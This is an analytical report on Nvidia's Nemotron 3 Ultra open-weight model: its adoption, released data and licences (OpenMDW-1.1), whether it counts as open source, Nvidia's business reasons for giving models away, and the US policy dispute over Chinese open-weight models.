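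Demand for open models has grown greatly. Fireworks AI, a hosting company, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They attribute the growth to models that can do paid coding and agent work, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Nemotron may account for some of this traffic, but Fireworks' total doesn't show how much.

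The number of companies hosting a model is a rough measure of commercial interest in it. Artificial Analysis lists four providers that sell access to Ultra. Muse Spark Open had at least six at launch, plus OpenRouter, though the two counts use different methods. Four providers are enough to let customers switch hosts, but that number doesn't suggest that companies are eager to offer Ultra.

Nvidia has an advantage as a Western developer. Lambert finds that Western open models get far more adoption than Chinese models with the same performance for their size, even though the Chinese models usually come out first. Ultra can't fully benefit because it performs worse than many Chinese models of similar size. In Lambert's view, the best American open models before October were largely irrelevant to customers who needed the strongest performance. The smaller Nemotron models may have better prospects,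 since companies that need a fast model for simple steps care less about whether it ranks at the top.

Another common measure is the number of derived models, which is supposed to show how many developers build on a model. Hugging Face lets people who upload a model name the one they started from, but the resulting count includes copies that nobody has trained further. For instance, Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF* is Nvidia's Bolt model converted to a file format that is popular for running models on personal computers. Such copies bring Nemotron to people who couldn't otherwise run it, but they add no new abilities.

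The count also misses some of the most serious uses, such as models that companies adapt and keep private. NAVER Cloud's HyperClova-X Next wouldn't normally count as a derivative either, because it uses Ultra's architecture but not its weights. Nemotron's influence through its datasets and methods could therefore be larger than the use of its models, and would hardly show up in download or traffic figures.

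## What is released, and under what licence

Nvidia publishes much more than Nemotron's weights. It puts a tick beside weights, data, recipe and tests for Nemotron 3 on its open source page, where it also calls a model that nobody can reproduce "just a licensed black box". The ticks are mostly fair, but the one for data needs a lot of qualification.

| Part | What a user can do with it | What is hard without it | What Nvidia released for Ultra |
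|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, post-train it, keep a version | Anything beyond renting access | Base model, finished model, four-bit version, and a model that grades answers |
| Training data | Look for errors, bias and leaked test questions | Finding out what the model learned from | Most of it, largely behind an approval form |
| Recipe | See the steps and settings of training | Repeating the training without guesswork | Technical report and instructions |
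| Code | Run and change the training steps | Doing so without writing new software | Training tools, many under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Tests | Repeat the published scores | Comparing models under the same conditions | Most tests, with exact settings |

People who use "open source" strictly expect more than the weights, because in ordinary software the source is the text that programmers edit. A finished program is hard to change without its source. Weights are easier to change, and the insurer could post-train Ultra without seeing its training data. But the insurer couldn't find out whether that data included outdated insurance law, or retrain the model with that law removed.

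### How much of the data is available

Ultra's model card lists 14.8 trillion tokens of training data in 226 datasets. The base training ran for 20 trillion tokens, so Nvidia must have used some text more than once. The card also lists the collections Nvidia offers for download. The largest are 9.1 trillion tokens of web text and 1.7 trillion of code from GitHub. Together with four smaller collections, they total about 12.0 trillion tokens, or 81 percent of the training data. This share is approximate because Nvidia may have left parts of these collections out of Ultra's training data, and users can get some of the remaining data from its original publishers.

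Apart from a sample, most of this data is available only with Nvidia's approval and under a contract, the Nvidia Data Agreement for Model Training. A user may train its own models on the data internally but may not share the data. It may publish scores for those models but needs Nvidia's consent to publish test results about the data itself. Either side can cancel with 30 days' notice, after which the user has 14 days to delete its copies of the data but keeps any models it has trained. Nvidia grants no rights to copyrighted text in the collections, and the user must cover Nvidia's losses if someone sues over how the user has used the data.

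A researcher who found errors in the web text could therefore train on a corrected version but couldn't put that version online for others. Nvidia's *LLM Info*, an August 2026 reference page apparently meant for chatbots, describes these collections as "the most restricted artifacts NVIDIA publishes".

The post-training data is much more open. Nvidia offers around 50 datasets under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse them, even commercially, if they give credit. Nvidia reports about 50 million post-training samples, 2 million reinforcement learning tasks and 55 environments across the Nemotron family. It is unknown what share of Ultra's own post-training data is public, because the model card lists the size of many datasets as "undisclosed". Nvidia says only that it has released "major portions" of the fine-tuning examples.

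The card also lists two groups of private datasets. The first comes from other companies, and Nvidia presumably has no right to redistribute it. It includes programming problems from HackerRank and about 1.6 million translation samples from the language-data company TAUS. The second group is Nvidia's own data, and Nvidia gives no reason for withholding it. Some of it is trivial, such as Minesweeper and Sudoku puzzles, but it also includes software-repair data for the OpenHands agent harness, which could matter a lot to anyone trying to repeat Ultra's agent training.

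Nvidia's documentation is incomplete, but it gives outsiders enough detail to question whether Ultra trained on its own test questions, which they couldn't do with most open-weight models. Nvidia graded Ultra on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and also lists the benchmark as one of two sources for a post-training dataset about choosing between software fixes. If the entry is accurate, Nvidia may have trained Ultra on some of the test questions, which would make its score of 70.7 on the benchmark less reliable. The entry could also be a labelling mistake, or Nvidia may have used the benchmark only to check the dataset. Outsiders would need the dataset to find out, and the card doesn't give its size.

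### Repeating the tests and the training

Users can reproduce most of Ultra's published scores because Nvidia released its evaluation software, with the settings for each test and fixed versions of the programs that run them. At release, these tools lacked six tests, and for some of them Nvidia used internal software that it planned to publish later. Unfortunately, the six include PinchBench and the search version of ProfBench, which Nvidia had kept out of the model's development.

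Repeating the training is a much bigger job, and no outside group seems to have retrained a Nemotron 3 model from the published materials and compared it with the original. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so Ultra's base training took about 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion = 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. A thousand GB200 GPUs running at a quarter of their peak four-bit speed would take about a month to do that. Few universities can afford this, and a company that can would probably prefer to train its own model. NAVER Cloud is doing roughly that, using Ultra's architecture and the Nemotron datasets. If its model turns out well, it will be some evidence that the methods work outside Nvidia, but it won't confirm Ultra's results.

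Nano has only 3 billion active parameters, so reproducing it would be far cheaper. The result couldn't match the original exactly if some data is missing, but similar scores would be good evidence that Nvidia has published the important parts.

### OpenMDW 1.1, clause by clause

Ultra and the Nemotron 3.5 models are released under OpenMDW-1.1 (Open Model, Data and Weights), a short licence from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open source projects. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) submitted the full text to the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the organisation that decides which software licences count as open source.

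OpenMDW covers a model and any data, documentation and software the publisher releases under it. The publisher chooses what to include, so a company could release only the weights. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* describes this as the main difference between OpenMDW and definitions of openness, which set out what a publisher has to share.

A user may "deal in the Model Materials without restriction", so the insurer can run Ultra, change it, sell the result or keep its adapted weights secret. The permission covers copyright, patents, database rights and trade secrets in the materials. If the licence covered only copyright, the insurer might be allowed to copy the weights but still be open to a patent claim for running them.

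The main requirement is that anyone who distributes the model or part of it must include the licence and any copyright or origin notices. The insurer would have to do this if it gave its adapted model to another insurer, but probably not if it only let customers ask the model questions.

A user loses all its rights under the licence if it sues anyone on the grounds that the materials infringe a patent or copyright. A newspaper that used Ultra, for example, would have to stop if it sued Nvidia for putting its articles in the training data. A user that was sued first can respond with a corresponding lawsuit without losing its rights.

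The licence places no limits on what users do with the model's output. They can use it to train a competing model, which providers of closed models often forbid.

The remaining clauses protect the publisher, which gives no warranty and accepts no liability. They also make the user "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the materials. Chestek (2026), a lawyer who replied to Dolan's submission, objected to this last requirement because nobody can clear the rights to trillions of tokens, especially if the publisher hasn't disclosed them. She feared that a publisher facing a lawsuit could claim that a user had failed to do this and terminate the user's licence. The wording partly supports her, because the permission is "subject to your compliance with this agreement". A court might instead treat the passage as a disclaimer, since it appears among other disclaimers, but a company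 building a business on Ultra would want its lawyers to review it.

### How the terms changed

Nvidia introduced its Open Model License in June 2024 and has since moved to more permissive terms. The table compares the October 2025 version of the Nvidia Open Model License, the Nvidia Nemotron Open Model License of December 2025, and OpenMDW-1.1, which the Linux Foundation (2026) released on May 28, a week before Ultra came out.

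| Term | Open Model License | Nemotron Open Model License | OpenMDW-1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes by Nvidia | Can update the terms to comply with law, and users must accept or stop | "Irrevocable" | No right to change or cancel at will, but no "irrevocable" either |
| Removing safety guardrails | Ends the licence, unless the user adds a similar guardrail | No restriction | No restriction |
| Rules on ethical use | Nvidia's Trustworthy AI terms | None | None |
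| Patents | Permission to make, use and sell | No explicit permission | Explicit permission |
| Suing for infringement | Ends the licence, even for a counterclaim | Same, and also covers claims about output | Ends the licence, except in response to a corresponding suit |
| Covering Nvidia's losses from third-party claims | Required | Required | Not required |

The biggest change for users came in December 2025, when Nvidia dropped the guardrail and ethics rules. Under the October terms, an insurer that post-trained a model and accidentally weakened its refusals could have lost the right to use it. OpenMDW then removed the duty to cover Nvidia's losses and made the patent permission explicit.

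Nvidia did not apply the new licence to its older models. *LLM Info* lists Nano and Super under the December licence. It lists Nano Omni, which also handles images, audio and video, under a third document with nearly the same terms, the Nvidia (2026) Open Model Agreement. The open source page is therefore wrong to give OpenMDW 1.1 as the licence for all of Nemotron 3. VentureBeat reported when Super launched in March 2026 that it came under the October licence, which includes the guardrail clause. Either Nvidia later changed Super's licence or one of the two accounts is mistaken.

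These details are easy to get wrong because, as of August, the download folders for Nano, Super and Ultra did not include the licence text. They only linked to a website, where the text could change without any change to the folder. A careful user would save a copy of the licence on the day they download the model.

### Does Nemotron 3 count as open source?

On its product page, Nvidia calls the Nemotron models "truly open source". *LLM Info* explains that this is inaccurate by the OSI's standard and recommends "open model" or "open weights" instead.

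The OSI's definition of open-source AI, published in October 2024, requires that everyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make this practical, the developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer doesn't have to release all the data, but it must describe the parts it can't share and explain where to get the parts that others publish or sell.

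Ultra comes fairly close to meeting the OSI's Open Source AI Definition. OpenMDW gives users the required freedoms, and much of the training code is under Apache 2.0, which the OSI approved long ago. The weights fail on a formality, because the definition requires OSI-approved terms and the OSI had not approved OpenMDW by the end of August 2026. The data information is a more serious problem. Nvidia names its private datasets but hardly describes them, and it doesn't disclose which model generated some of the synthetic data. A skilled person could build something similar, but would have to guess at parts of the post-training.

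The licence review was still going on in late August. McCoy Smith, quoted in the discussion by Fontana (2026), explained that the OSI judges AI licences against both its software definition and its AI definition. Richard Fontana, who works at the software company Red Hat, argued in a message, to which Dolan replied, that OpenMDW should not get easier treatment as an AI licence, because developers can also use it for ordinary code. Approval would settle only the licence question and would not add detail to Ultra's thin data descriptions.

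Few models meet the full definition. TechTarget reported that in May 2026 Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk looked at 40 models with available weights and found that none qualified. The OSI had found in 2024 that Olmo, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (AI2), met the definition, so O'Grady either left Olmo out or judged more strictly.

AI2's release of Olmo 3 in November 2025 was more complete. It included the weights, training data, code, training logs and many intermediate versions of the model. Anyone can download the data and share a corrected copy. The largest Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, is much smaller than Ultra, but it is the better choice for a scientist studying how a particular document affected a model.

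Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash is more typical of Chinese open models. It comes under the MIT License, which is OSI-approved and shorter than OpenMDW, so its legal terms are at least as good as Ultra's for most purposes. But Z.ai generally doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't search it for test questions as they can with much of Nvidia's. Nvidia also distributes a copy of the model, and its page *GLM-5.3 Flash* lists Nvidia's own Open Model Agreement as the download terms. Users who get the model from Z.ai instead avoid that agreement's requirement to cover Nvidia's losses.

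### Terms for members' work and for Nemotron 4

Prime Intellect is the only coalition member known to have announced terms for its contributions. It chose Apache 2.0 and CC BY 4.0, presumably the first for software and the second for data. Both allow commercial use and require credit, and Apache 2.0 also includes a patent licence. Anyone could still use the environments already released if Nvidia stopped maintaining the coalition's models or Prime Intellect left the coalition.

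The other members' terms are probably in private contracts. A member's software can keep its own licence inside a Nemotron release. One participant in the *For Approval* discussion concluded that an MIT-licensed component bundled with a model would probably stay under MIT and outside OpenMDW. This works for a file that users can separate from the package, such as a test or a scorer. Training data is different because its effect is spread through the weights, which Nvidia licenses as a whole. A member such as CrowdStrike would have to settle before training whether Nvidia may use its data for a model that anyone can download, change and sell.

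Nvidia does not seem to have announced a licence for Nemotron 4. OpenMDW-1.1 is the most likely choice, since the Linux Foundation reported in May that Nvidia would adopt it for future Nemotron releases. Nvidia would also need Mistral's agreement to license any rights Mistral holds in the weights of the joint base model. According to IT之家, Briski said at the December preview that companies would be able to use Nemotron 4's training datasets and tools for post-training while keeping their own data on their own machines. She did not say how much of the data Nvidia would release, or whether the base-training collections would again come with a 30-day cancellation clause.

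## Why a chip maker pays for models it gives away

A company can download Nemotron 3 Ultra, build a business on it and never pay Nvidia for the model. Nvidia has to earn its return elsewhere, mostly from chips. A small rise in chip sales would cover the cost of the models, though it is hard to show that open models cause such a rise.

### What the $26 billion covers

In March 2026, Wired reported that Nvidia would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. The figure came from a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Nvidia executives confirmed the plans in interviews, according to The Decoder. The $26 billion is probably the total of Nvidia's long-term contracts to rent computing from cloud companies, rather than a budget for Nemotron and its sister models. Nvidia also uses that computing for other work.

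Nvidia reported this same $26 billion as "multi-year cloud service agreement commitments", due over a little more than five years, in a note to its quarterly accounts quoted in *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*. The total had been $12.6 billion three months earlier, according to *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). The same article quotes Nvidia as saying the computing was for "research and development efforts and DGX Cloud offerings". Nvidia trains the coalition's joint model on DGX Cloud, but that wording could cover almost any research at the company.

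Nvidia has since described the contracts more narrowly. In its quarterly report for the period ending July 26, 2026, it put them at $29 billion and tied them to "our open models, such as NVIDIA Nemotron, Cosmos, and GR00T", and to its self-driving software. Cosmos models simulate the physical world, and GR00T models control humanoid robots. The table shows how much is due and when, in billions of dollars.

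| Fiscal year (ends in January) | October 2025 report | July 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 (last quarter only) | – |
| 2027 | 6 | 3 (second half only) |
| 2028 | 6 | 8 |
| 2029 | 5 | 7 |
| 2030 | 4 | 6 |
| 2031 | 4 (includes later years) | 4 |
| 2032 and later | – | 1 |
| Total | 26 | 29 |

Open models are therefore a main purpose of these contracts, but Nvidia doesn't break down the total by language models, robots and cars. The total also leaves out salaries, purchased data and the computers Nvidia owns. Nvidia's whole research and development budget was $18.5 billion in fiscal 2026. Nemotron could cost well below $26 billion or, less probably, more than that.

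Either way, Nvidia can afford it. In November, Nvidia reported net income of $65.3 billion for the October 2026 quarter alone. If Nvidia does spend $26 billion on open models, at $5.2 billion a year, about $7 billion of extra sales a year would cover it, because the company keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs. That is 1.5 percent of its annual sales at the October quarter's rate. Covering the $8 billion due in fiscal 2028 would take extra sales of about 2.3 percent.

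The Next Platform argued in March that Nvidia is perhaps the only company that can afford to give its models away, because it earns the money back on AI systems. It said that giving models away might eventually cost Meta too much. Meta has since released Muse Spark Open, so Nvidia is not yet the only company doing this. But Meta doesn't sell the chips that other companies run the model on.

### Models and chips as complements

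The standard explanation is that models and chips are complements, products that people use together. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. The programmer Joel Spolsky turned this principle into business advice in his 2002 essay *Strategy Letter V*: "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." A company commoditizes a product by getting so many interchangeable versions of it onto the market that nobody can charge much for it.

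Spolsky used the idea to explain why large companies were paying to develop free software. IBM was becoming a consulting business, and cheap software left its clients with more money for consultants. Sun and Hewlett-Packard sold computers, so they paid programmers to improve Gnome, a free desktop for those computers. Nvidia came close to giving the same reason in its annual report for fiscal 2026, where it wrote that it had sped up its releases of Nemotron and Cosmos "in support of market development".

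A small model shows how much a free complement can be worth. Let m be the price of using an AI model and h the price of the chips to run it, for the same amount of work. Users need both, so they look at the sum. Chip sales are

Q = a − b(m + h)

where a is the number of chips people would take if everything were free, and b is the number of sales lost for each extra unit of price. If a chip costs c to make, the seller's profit is (h − c) × Q. A higher chip price brings in more per chip but loses sales, and profit is highest at

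h = (a/b − m + c) ÷ 2

The table uses a = 100, b = 1 and c = 20.

| | Model costs 20 | Model is free, same chip price | Model is free, best chip price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip price | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| User pays in total | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Chips sold | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Chip maker's profit | 900 | 1,500 | 1,600 |

Making the model free raises the chip maker's profit from 900 to 1,600, so it should do this if the model costs less than 700 to develop. The chip maker captures half of the users' saving by charging 10 more for the chip. Most of the gain doesn't depend on this price increase, because profit would reach 1,500 even at the old chip price.

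The argument also holds when chips are scarce. If the chip maker can produce only 30 chips, it can raise the price to 70 and again earn 1,500. Users would then pay 70 in total, as before, so the free model would not benefit them.

In Spolsky's account, Netscape was already giving its browser away to sell servers when it published the code, hoping that outsiders would do some of the work and lower its development costs. Nvidia, which sells the chips, could benefit from the coalition in much the same way. Tests from Cursor and training environments from Prime Intellect make Nemotron cheaper for Nvidia to develop, or better for the same money.

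### How well the argument fits Nvidia

In the example, one company brings the model's price down from 20 to zero. Nvidia did not have to do this alone, because strong Chinese models were already free. If they had pushed the price down to 5, the chip maker would earn about 1,406 before spending anything on models of its own, and a free Nemotron would add only about 194. Nvidia therefore also profits from the free models its Chinese competitors release. But a bank that refuses to use Chinese models may still face the old price of 20, and Nemotron would be worth much more to Nvidia with such customers.

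Free weights also cost money to use. Spolsky warned against treating free software as free, because a buyer has to pay to set it up, retrain staff and convert old processes. If those costs come to 10 for the insurer from the first section, its cost of using a model falls from 20 to 10 instead of to 0, and the chip maker's gain drops from 700 to 325.

More seriously, Nemotron may not be good enough to affect prices. Ultra is too far behind Claude Opus 5.5 to force Anthropic to cut the price of Opus. Spolsky foresaw this problem for the makers of graphics chips, of which Nvidia was one. He wrote that they couldn't easily commoditize video games because somebody who wants to play Halo won't accept another game. He thought it "incredibly hard for hardware to commoditize software" in general, since even small differences between programs make switching a pain.

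Language models are probably easier to swap than office programs were in 2002, though an agent needs retesting after each switch. Several models are good enough for the simple steps that an agent repeats thousands of times, and Nemotron could plausibly push down prices for that work. Its effect on the prices of the most capable models must be close to zero at present.

Competing chip makers also benefit from free models. In the example, a free model brings 20 extra chip sales at the old price, worth 600. If rivals make half of those sales, Nvidia gets 300. With Chinese models already holding the price at 5, its gain would be below 100. In *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, a section of the same annual report, Nvidia warned investors of a worse outcome from open-source AI: "if deployed on our competitors' platforms, it could reduce demand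 for our products". Nvidia therefore has a good reason to publish Ultra in its own four-bit format, which runs best on its chips.

Nvidia also loses when model prices fall, because closed laboratories are large customers. It estimated in the annual report that "one AI research and deployment company", which it did not name, had contributed a meaningful amount of its fiscal 2026 revenue by renting computing from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words. In the example, the laboratories take in 20 × 30 = 600 when the model costs 20. If they spend half of that on training chips, on which the chip maker earns 60 percent, a free model removes 180 of chip profit and cuts the gain from 700 to 520.

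Nvidia advertises Nemotron as needing less computing than competing models, which could reduce demand for its chips. Investors had a similar worry in January 2025, when DeepSeek's efficient model made them doubt how much hardware AI would need. Suppose a new model halves the chips needed for each task in the last column of the table. At the same chip price, a task now costs 30 instead of 60, so users run 70 tasks instead of 40, but these need only 35 chips and profit falls to 1,400. If the chip maker raises its price to 110, it sells only 22.5 chips but earns 2,025. Efficiency can therefore raise Nvidia's profit if customers will pay more for a chip that does more work, which is more likely when the model runs much better on Nvidia's chips than on other chips.

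After these deductions, the gain is much smaller than 700 and could be very small. But Nvidia needs only about 1.5 percent more sales, so even a weak effect might pay for the models. Outsiders are unlikely to detect an effect that small while Nvidia's revenue is doubling every year for other reasons.

### Finding out what future chips need

Nvidia has engineering reasons to train large models, regardless of their price. Kari Briski told Wired that the company builds them "to stretch our systems", testing storage and networking as well as the processors, and to "build out our hardware architecture roadmap". Huang said at GTC that Nvidia had invested billions of dollars in AI infrastructure partly to develop its own inference software.

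The evidence for this motive is good. In training Ultra, Nvidia learned that rounding wiped out the model's smallest weight adjustments, and work on the smaller models showed which layers needed more precision than four-bit numbers provide. Nvidia releases a new data center architecture every year, so it would much rather find such problems itself than hear about them from a large customer with faulty chips. OpenAI and Google could teach Nvidia a lot about large-scale training, but they have reasons to keep their model designs private, and Google sells a competing chip.

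This motive explains why Nvidia trains models, but it is a weaker explanation of why Nvidia gives them away. Nvidia could have learned what it needed from training Ultra without releasing it. Publishing a model does bring some engineering benefits, though. Projects such as vLLM write fast code for it, and other developers may copy its design, as NAVER Cloud is doing with Ultra. When they do, Nvidia has more customers whose models suit the chips it is planning.

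### Buyers that design their own chips

Nvidia depends on a few large buyers. In fiscal 2026, one direct customer accounted for 22 percent of its revenue and another for 14 percent. In the first half of fiscal 2027, three direct customers accounted for 16, 15 and 13 percent. Some of these customers may be manufacturers that build servers for other companies, so the percentages are only a rough guide to who uses the chips. The split by type of buyer is clearer, with hyperscale customers such as Google and Microsoft making up 56 percent of data center revenue in the October quarter.

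Several of these customers design their own chips. Google has its TPUs, Amazon has Trainium and Microsoft has Maia, and in March 2026 Meta was preparing to deploy four new chips of its own. Such a company can spread the design cost over a very large number of servers, and it employs engineers who can write the software. It may never replace Nvidia completely, but it can use its own chip to bargain for a better price, which the insurer can't do.

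Open models help Nvidia sell to buyers like the insurer. An insurer that uses a closed model leaves the choice of chip to the laboratory and its cloud provider, which may well choose a TPU. An insurer that downloads Nemotron chooses its own hardware, and Nvidia's is the obvious choice. (It could also run the model on rented Amazon or Google chips, so the download doesn't guarantee Nvidia a sale.)

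The rapid growth in sales to Nvidia's other data center customers fits this motive but doesn't show that open models contributed much to it. The group includes AI clouds such as CoreWeave, which rent computing to the big laboratories as well as to smaller firms. The line between this group and the hyperscale group is also unclear. In the July quarter, Nvidia moved one unnamed company into the hyperscale group because that company's business model had changed. Nvidia does not report how much it sells to companies that run open models.

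Matuschak gives another reason why cheap complements protect a company in *Commoditize your complement*. Rivals that earn little from the complement find it harder to expand into the company's main business. For example, a laboratory with thin profits on its models has less money for designing chips. This might apply to OpenAI, which announced a chip project with Broadcom in October 2025 and depends on model revenue and investors' money. It hardly applies to Google, which can pay for TPUs with advertising revenue however cheap models become.

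### Selling to governments

In his GTC keynote, Huang said Nemotron "allows us to help every country build their sovereign AI". A government that wants AI under its own control can't get the weights of GPT or Claude, so it needs an open model, people who can adapt it to the country's languages and laws, and a data center full of chips. Nvidia can give away the model, training data and instructions, and sell the government the chips.

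Japan provides the best evidence. In its results for the July 2026 quarter, Nvidia reported a partnership with the Japanese government and industrial leaders to launch what it called "the world's first national AI infrastructure", and said that leading Japanese companies, startups and research institutions were building specialised models with Nemotron. Nvidia did not describe Nemotron as a condition of the deal or put a number on the chip sales, so Nemotron may have had little to do with them. In the same results, Nvidia reported 35 new supercomputers in development across Europe, but laboratories would probably buy most of those for climate science and physics even without Nemotron.

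A government could also run Alibaba's Qwen on the same Nvidia chips, and Nvidia would earn just as much from the hardware. Nemotron helps Nvidia make the sale mainly where officials won't accept a Chinese model, or where a local laboratory needs the data and recipes to train its own model. Both conditions are fairly common. Sarvam and UK-LLM, the English and Welsh project, are examples of laboratories that need the data and recipes.

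### Models tuned for Huawei chips

Nvidia also has to worry that the strongest free models will run best on a competitor's chips. Reports in early 2026 suggested that DeepSeek had trained a new model entirely on chips from Huawei, the Chinese company under US sanctions. The Decoder suggested that if the reports were true, more companies and researchers might move to Huawei hardware, particularly in China, and that Nvidia's own open models could act as a counterweight.

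A model trained on Huawei chips could still run on Nvidia's, because tuning a model for a particular chip mostly affects speed and convenience. The developer picks number formats that Huawei's chips handle well and writes its fastest code for those chips first. A hosting company in Malaysia, for example, might then find that the most popular open model costs less to run on Huawei hardware. If that happened with several models in a row, programmers would learn Huawei's tools and build the next models with them.

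Wired asked Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, about this competition. He answered diplomatically that Nvidia is an American company that works with companies around the world, and that "it's in our interest to make the ecosystem diverse and strong everywhere".

The threat was still uncertain at the time. According to other reports, DeepSeek was training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules barred it from buying, after an attempt with Huawei's chips failed because of unstable performance and immature software. Nemotron can't do much for Nvidia in China in any case. US licence requirements for the H20, a chip Nvidia sold there, led to a $4.5 billion charge in fiscal 2026, and China's leadership wants to avoid depending on Nvidia again. In its forecast for the quarter to January 2027, Nvidia assumes no revenue from data center processors in China, according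 to secwatch.observer. If free American models protect Nvidia's sales from Huawei, they will do so in countries where both companies can sell.

### Does Nvidia compete with its customers?

One objection is that Nvidia gives models away while selling chips to companies that charge for theirs. *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion* raised this objection in the case of OpenAI, in which Nvidia had invested $30 billion while building the means to compete directly with its models. Huang said that investment "might be the last". Several coalition members, including Mistral and Reflection AI, could make the same complaint because their businesses depend on their own models.

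Huang replied that the future is "proprietary and open". Briski reasoned that companies will use several models together, each suited to a different job, so open and closed models can both grow. An insurance agent might send a difficult liability question to Claude and use Nemotron to sort the day's 5,000 emails. If the cheap model makes the whole system affordable, Anthropic could gain a customer.

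This reply is hard to reconcile with the complement argument. Nemotron lowers the price of models only if it takes business from companies that charge for them, or threatens to. If it does neither, Nvidia gains only from new uses, such as the 5,000 emails. Nvidia can defend both positions for now, because Nemotron is too weak to threaten the best closed models and may be good enough for the emails. If a Nemotron 4 matched Claude, Nvidia would have to choose between the two positions, and the laboratories would have a stronger reason to move their work to other companies' chips.

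Nvidia's contracts suggest it wants to keep OpenAI as a customer. In August 2026, it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for Ohio data centers that an OpenAI affiliate will use. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. The maximum guarantee is more than three times the combined value of the cloud contracts that support Nvidia's open models and self-driving software.

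### Does it lock users in?

The Decoder described Nvidia's spending as partly a way to keep developers locked into its hardware. Neither the licence nor most of the design ties Nemotron to Nvidia's chips, so any lock-in comes from convenience. Nvidia tests its models on its own chips first and publishes its fastest settings for them, and busy engineers usually choose the option that already works.

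Users can escape this kind of lock-in, but they may have to pay for the engineering. For example, an insurer might reasonably stay with Nvidia if AMD hardware would save it $200,000 a year but two engineers would need six months to get the same speed. A hosting company with a thousand times the traffic would switch.

The concern grew in September, when Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware wrote in its headline that Nvidia "gains control of major AI model distribution platform". As the owner, Nvidia could favour its own models in search results or make its chips the default for running models on the site. Huang answered that the site would continue to support competing chips and clouds, and promised that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it.

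That promise rules out the crudest form of lock-in, but Nvidia's products could still get better placement or faster support, which would be harder to notice. Huang made the promise as chief executive, and Nvidia announced that he gave up his board seat when he resigned. His successors can keep or change his policy. Outsiders could check for changes by comparing how quickly new models on Hugging Face get working versions for AMD and Google chips before and after the sale.

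### Does it finance its own demand?

The most serious objection is that Nvidia invests in companies that buy its chips, rents computing from them and guarantees their debts. These deals involve far more money than Nemotron costs. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reported that Nvidia had used more than $70 billion of its cash in fiscal 2026 to buy shares of partners and customers, and that critics had called its deals with OpenAI and CoreWeave circular.

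The $70 billion probably overstates those purchases. Bloomberg's breakdown includes $40.6 billion of marketable securities, which in Nvidia's accounts include government and corporate bonds as well as shares. The $17.5 billion that Nvidia put into private companies and infrastructure funds is a firmer figure. Nvidia acknowledged that some of these companies make AI models and buy its products, directly or through cloud providers.

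If all $17.5 billion had come back as chip orders, it would have made up 8 percent of that year's revenue. The share could now be larger, because Nvidia added $31 billion of private holdings in the first half of fiscal 2027, equal to 17 percent of revenue in that period. The actual shares must be lower, because investees also spend money on salaries and electricity. But a startup with Nvidia as a shareholder can borrow more easily and may spend the loan on chips as well.

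Part of what Nvidia spends on Nemotron also comes back to the company as sales. Suppose a cloud company rents $100 million of computing to Nvidia and spends $60 million of that on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia earns about $45 million in gross profit on the hardware, so its net cost for the computing is about $55 million. Open models therefore cost Nvidia less than they appear to, but $60 million of its reported sales was paid for with its own money. These amounts are small for Nvidia. Even if all $8 billion due in fiscal 2028 came back as orders, it would be less than 2 percent of revenue at the October quarter's rate.

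Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, who became interim chief executive when Huang left, defended the commitments as a way to "capitalize on the substantial growth ahead of us" (Jon Peddie Research, 2026). In its annual report, Nvidia argued that its investments support its technology plans and the wider AI industry, but warned that the startups might never become profitable. Both statements are compatible with the criticism. The deals will have helped customers build sooner if demand keeps growing, but if it falls, Nvidia will lose sales and investments at the same time and may have to pay on its guarantees. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* likewise concluded that the strategy secures customers and power but exposes Nvidia to those customers' financial trouble.

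Open models could reduce this problem. An insurer that buys servers to run Nemotron pays with policyholders' premiums, money from outside the AI industry. The more such buyers Nvidia has, the less it needs to support its own customers. Nvidia has not published figures showing that Nemotron brings in many such buyers.

Nvidia has also promised to pay for $36 billion of computing at AI clouds that buy its hardware, in addition to the $29 billion of contracts for its own research. The clouds may sell this capacity to other customers at a better price, and Nvidia's obligation shrinks as other customers use the capacity or Nvidia uses it for research. In a slump, few others would want it, so Nvidia would have to pay for idle chips. Training more free models would be one of the few useful things it could do with them.

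## The political case for open weights and the dispute over safety

In public, Nvidia and its partners mostly defend open models on political grounds. They made their fullest case in July 2026, when some US officials were talking about banning Chinese open-weight models.

### How Kimi K3 started the dispute

On July 16, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors were alarmed and policymakers in Washington began to discuss a crackdown, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026). Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which means training Kimi on Fable's output. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent compared such distillation to theft and suggested sanctions, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke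 with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*.

Some officials already wanted to act against Chinese models in 2025, when the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The listing would have barred American companies from dealing with those laboratories without a licence. The administration also considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

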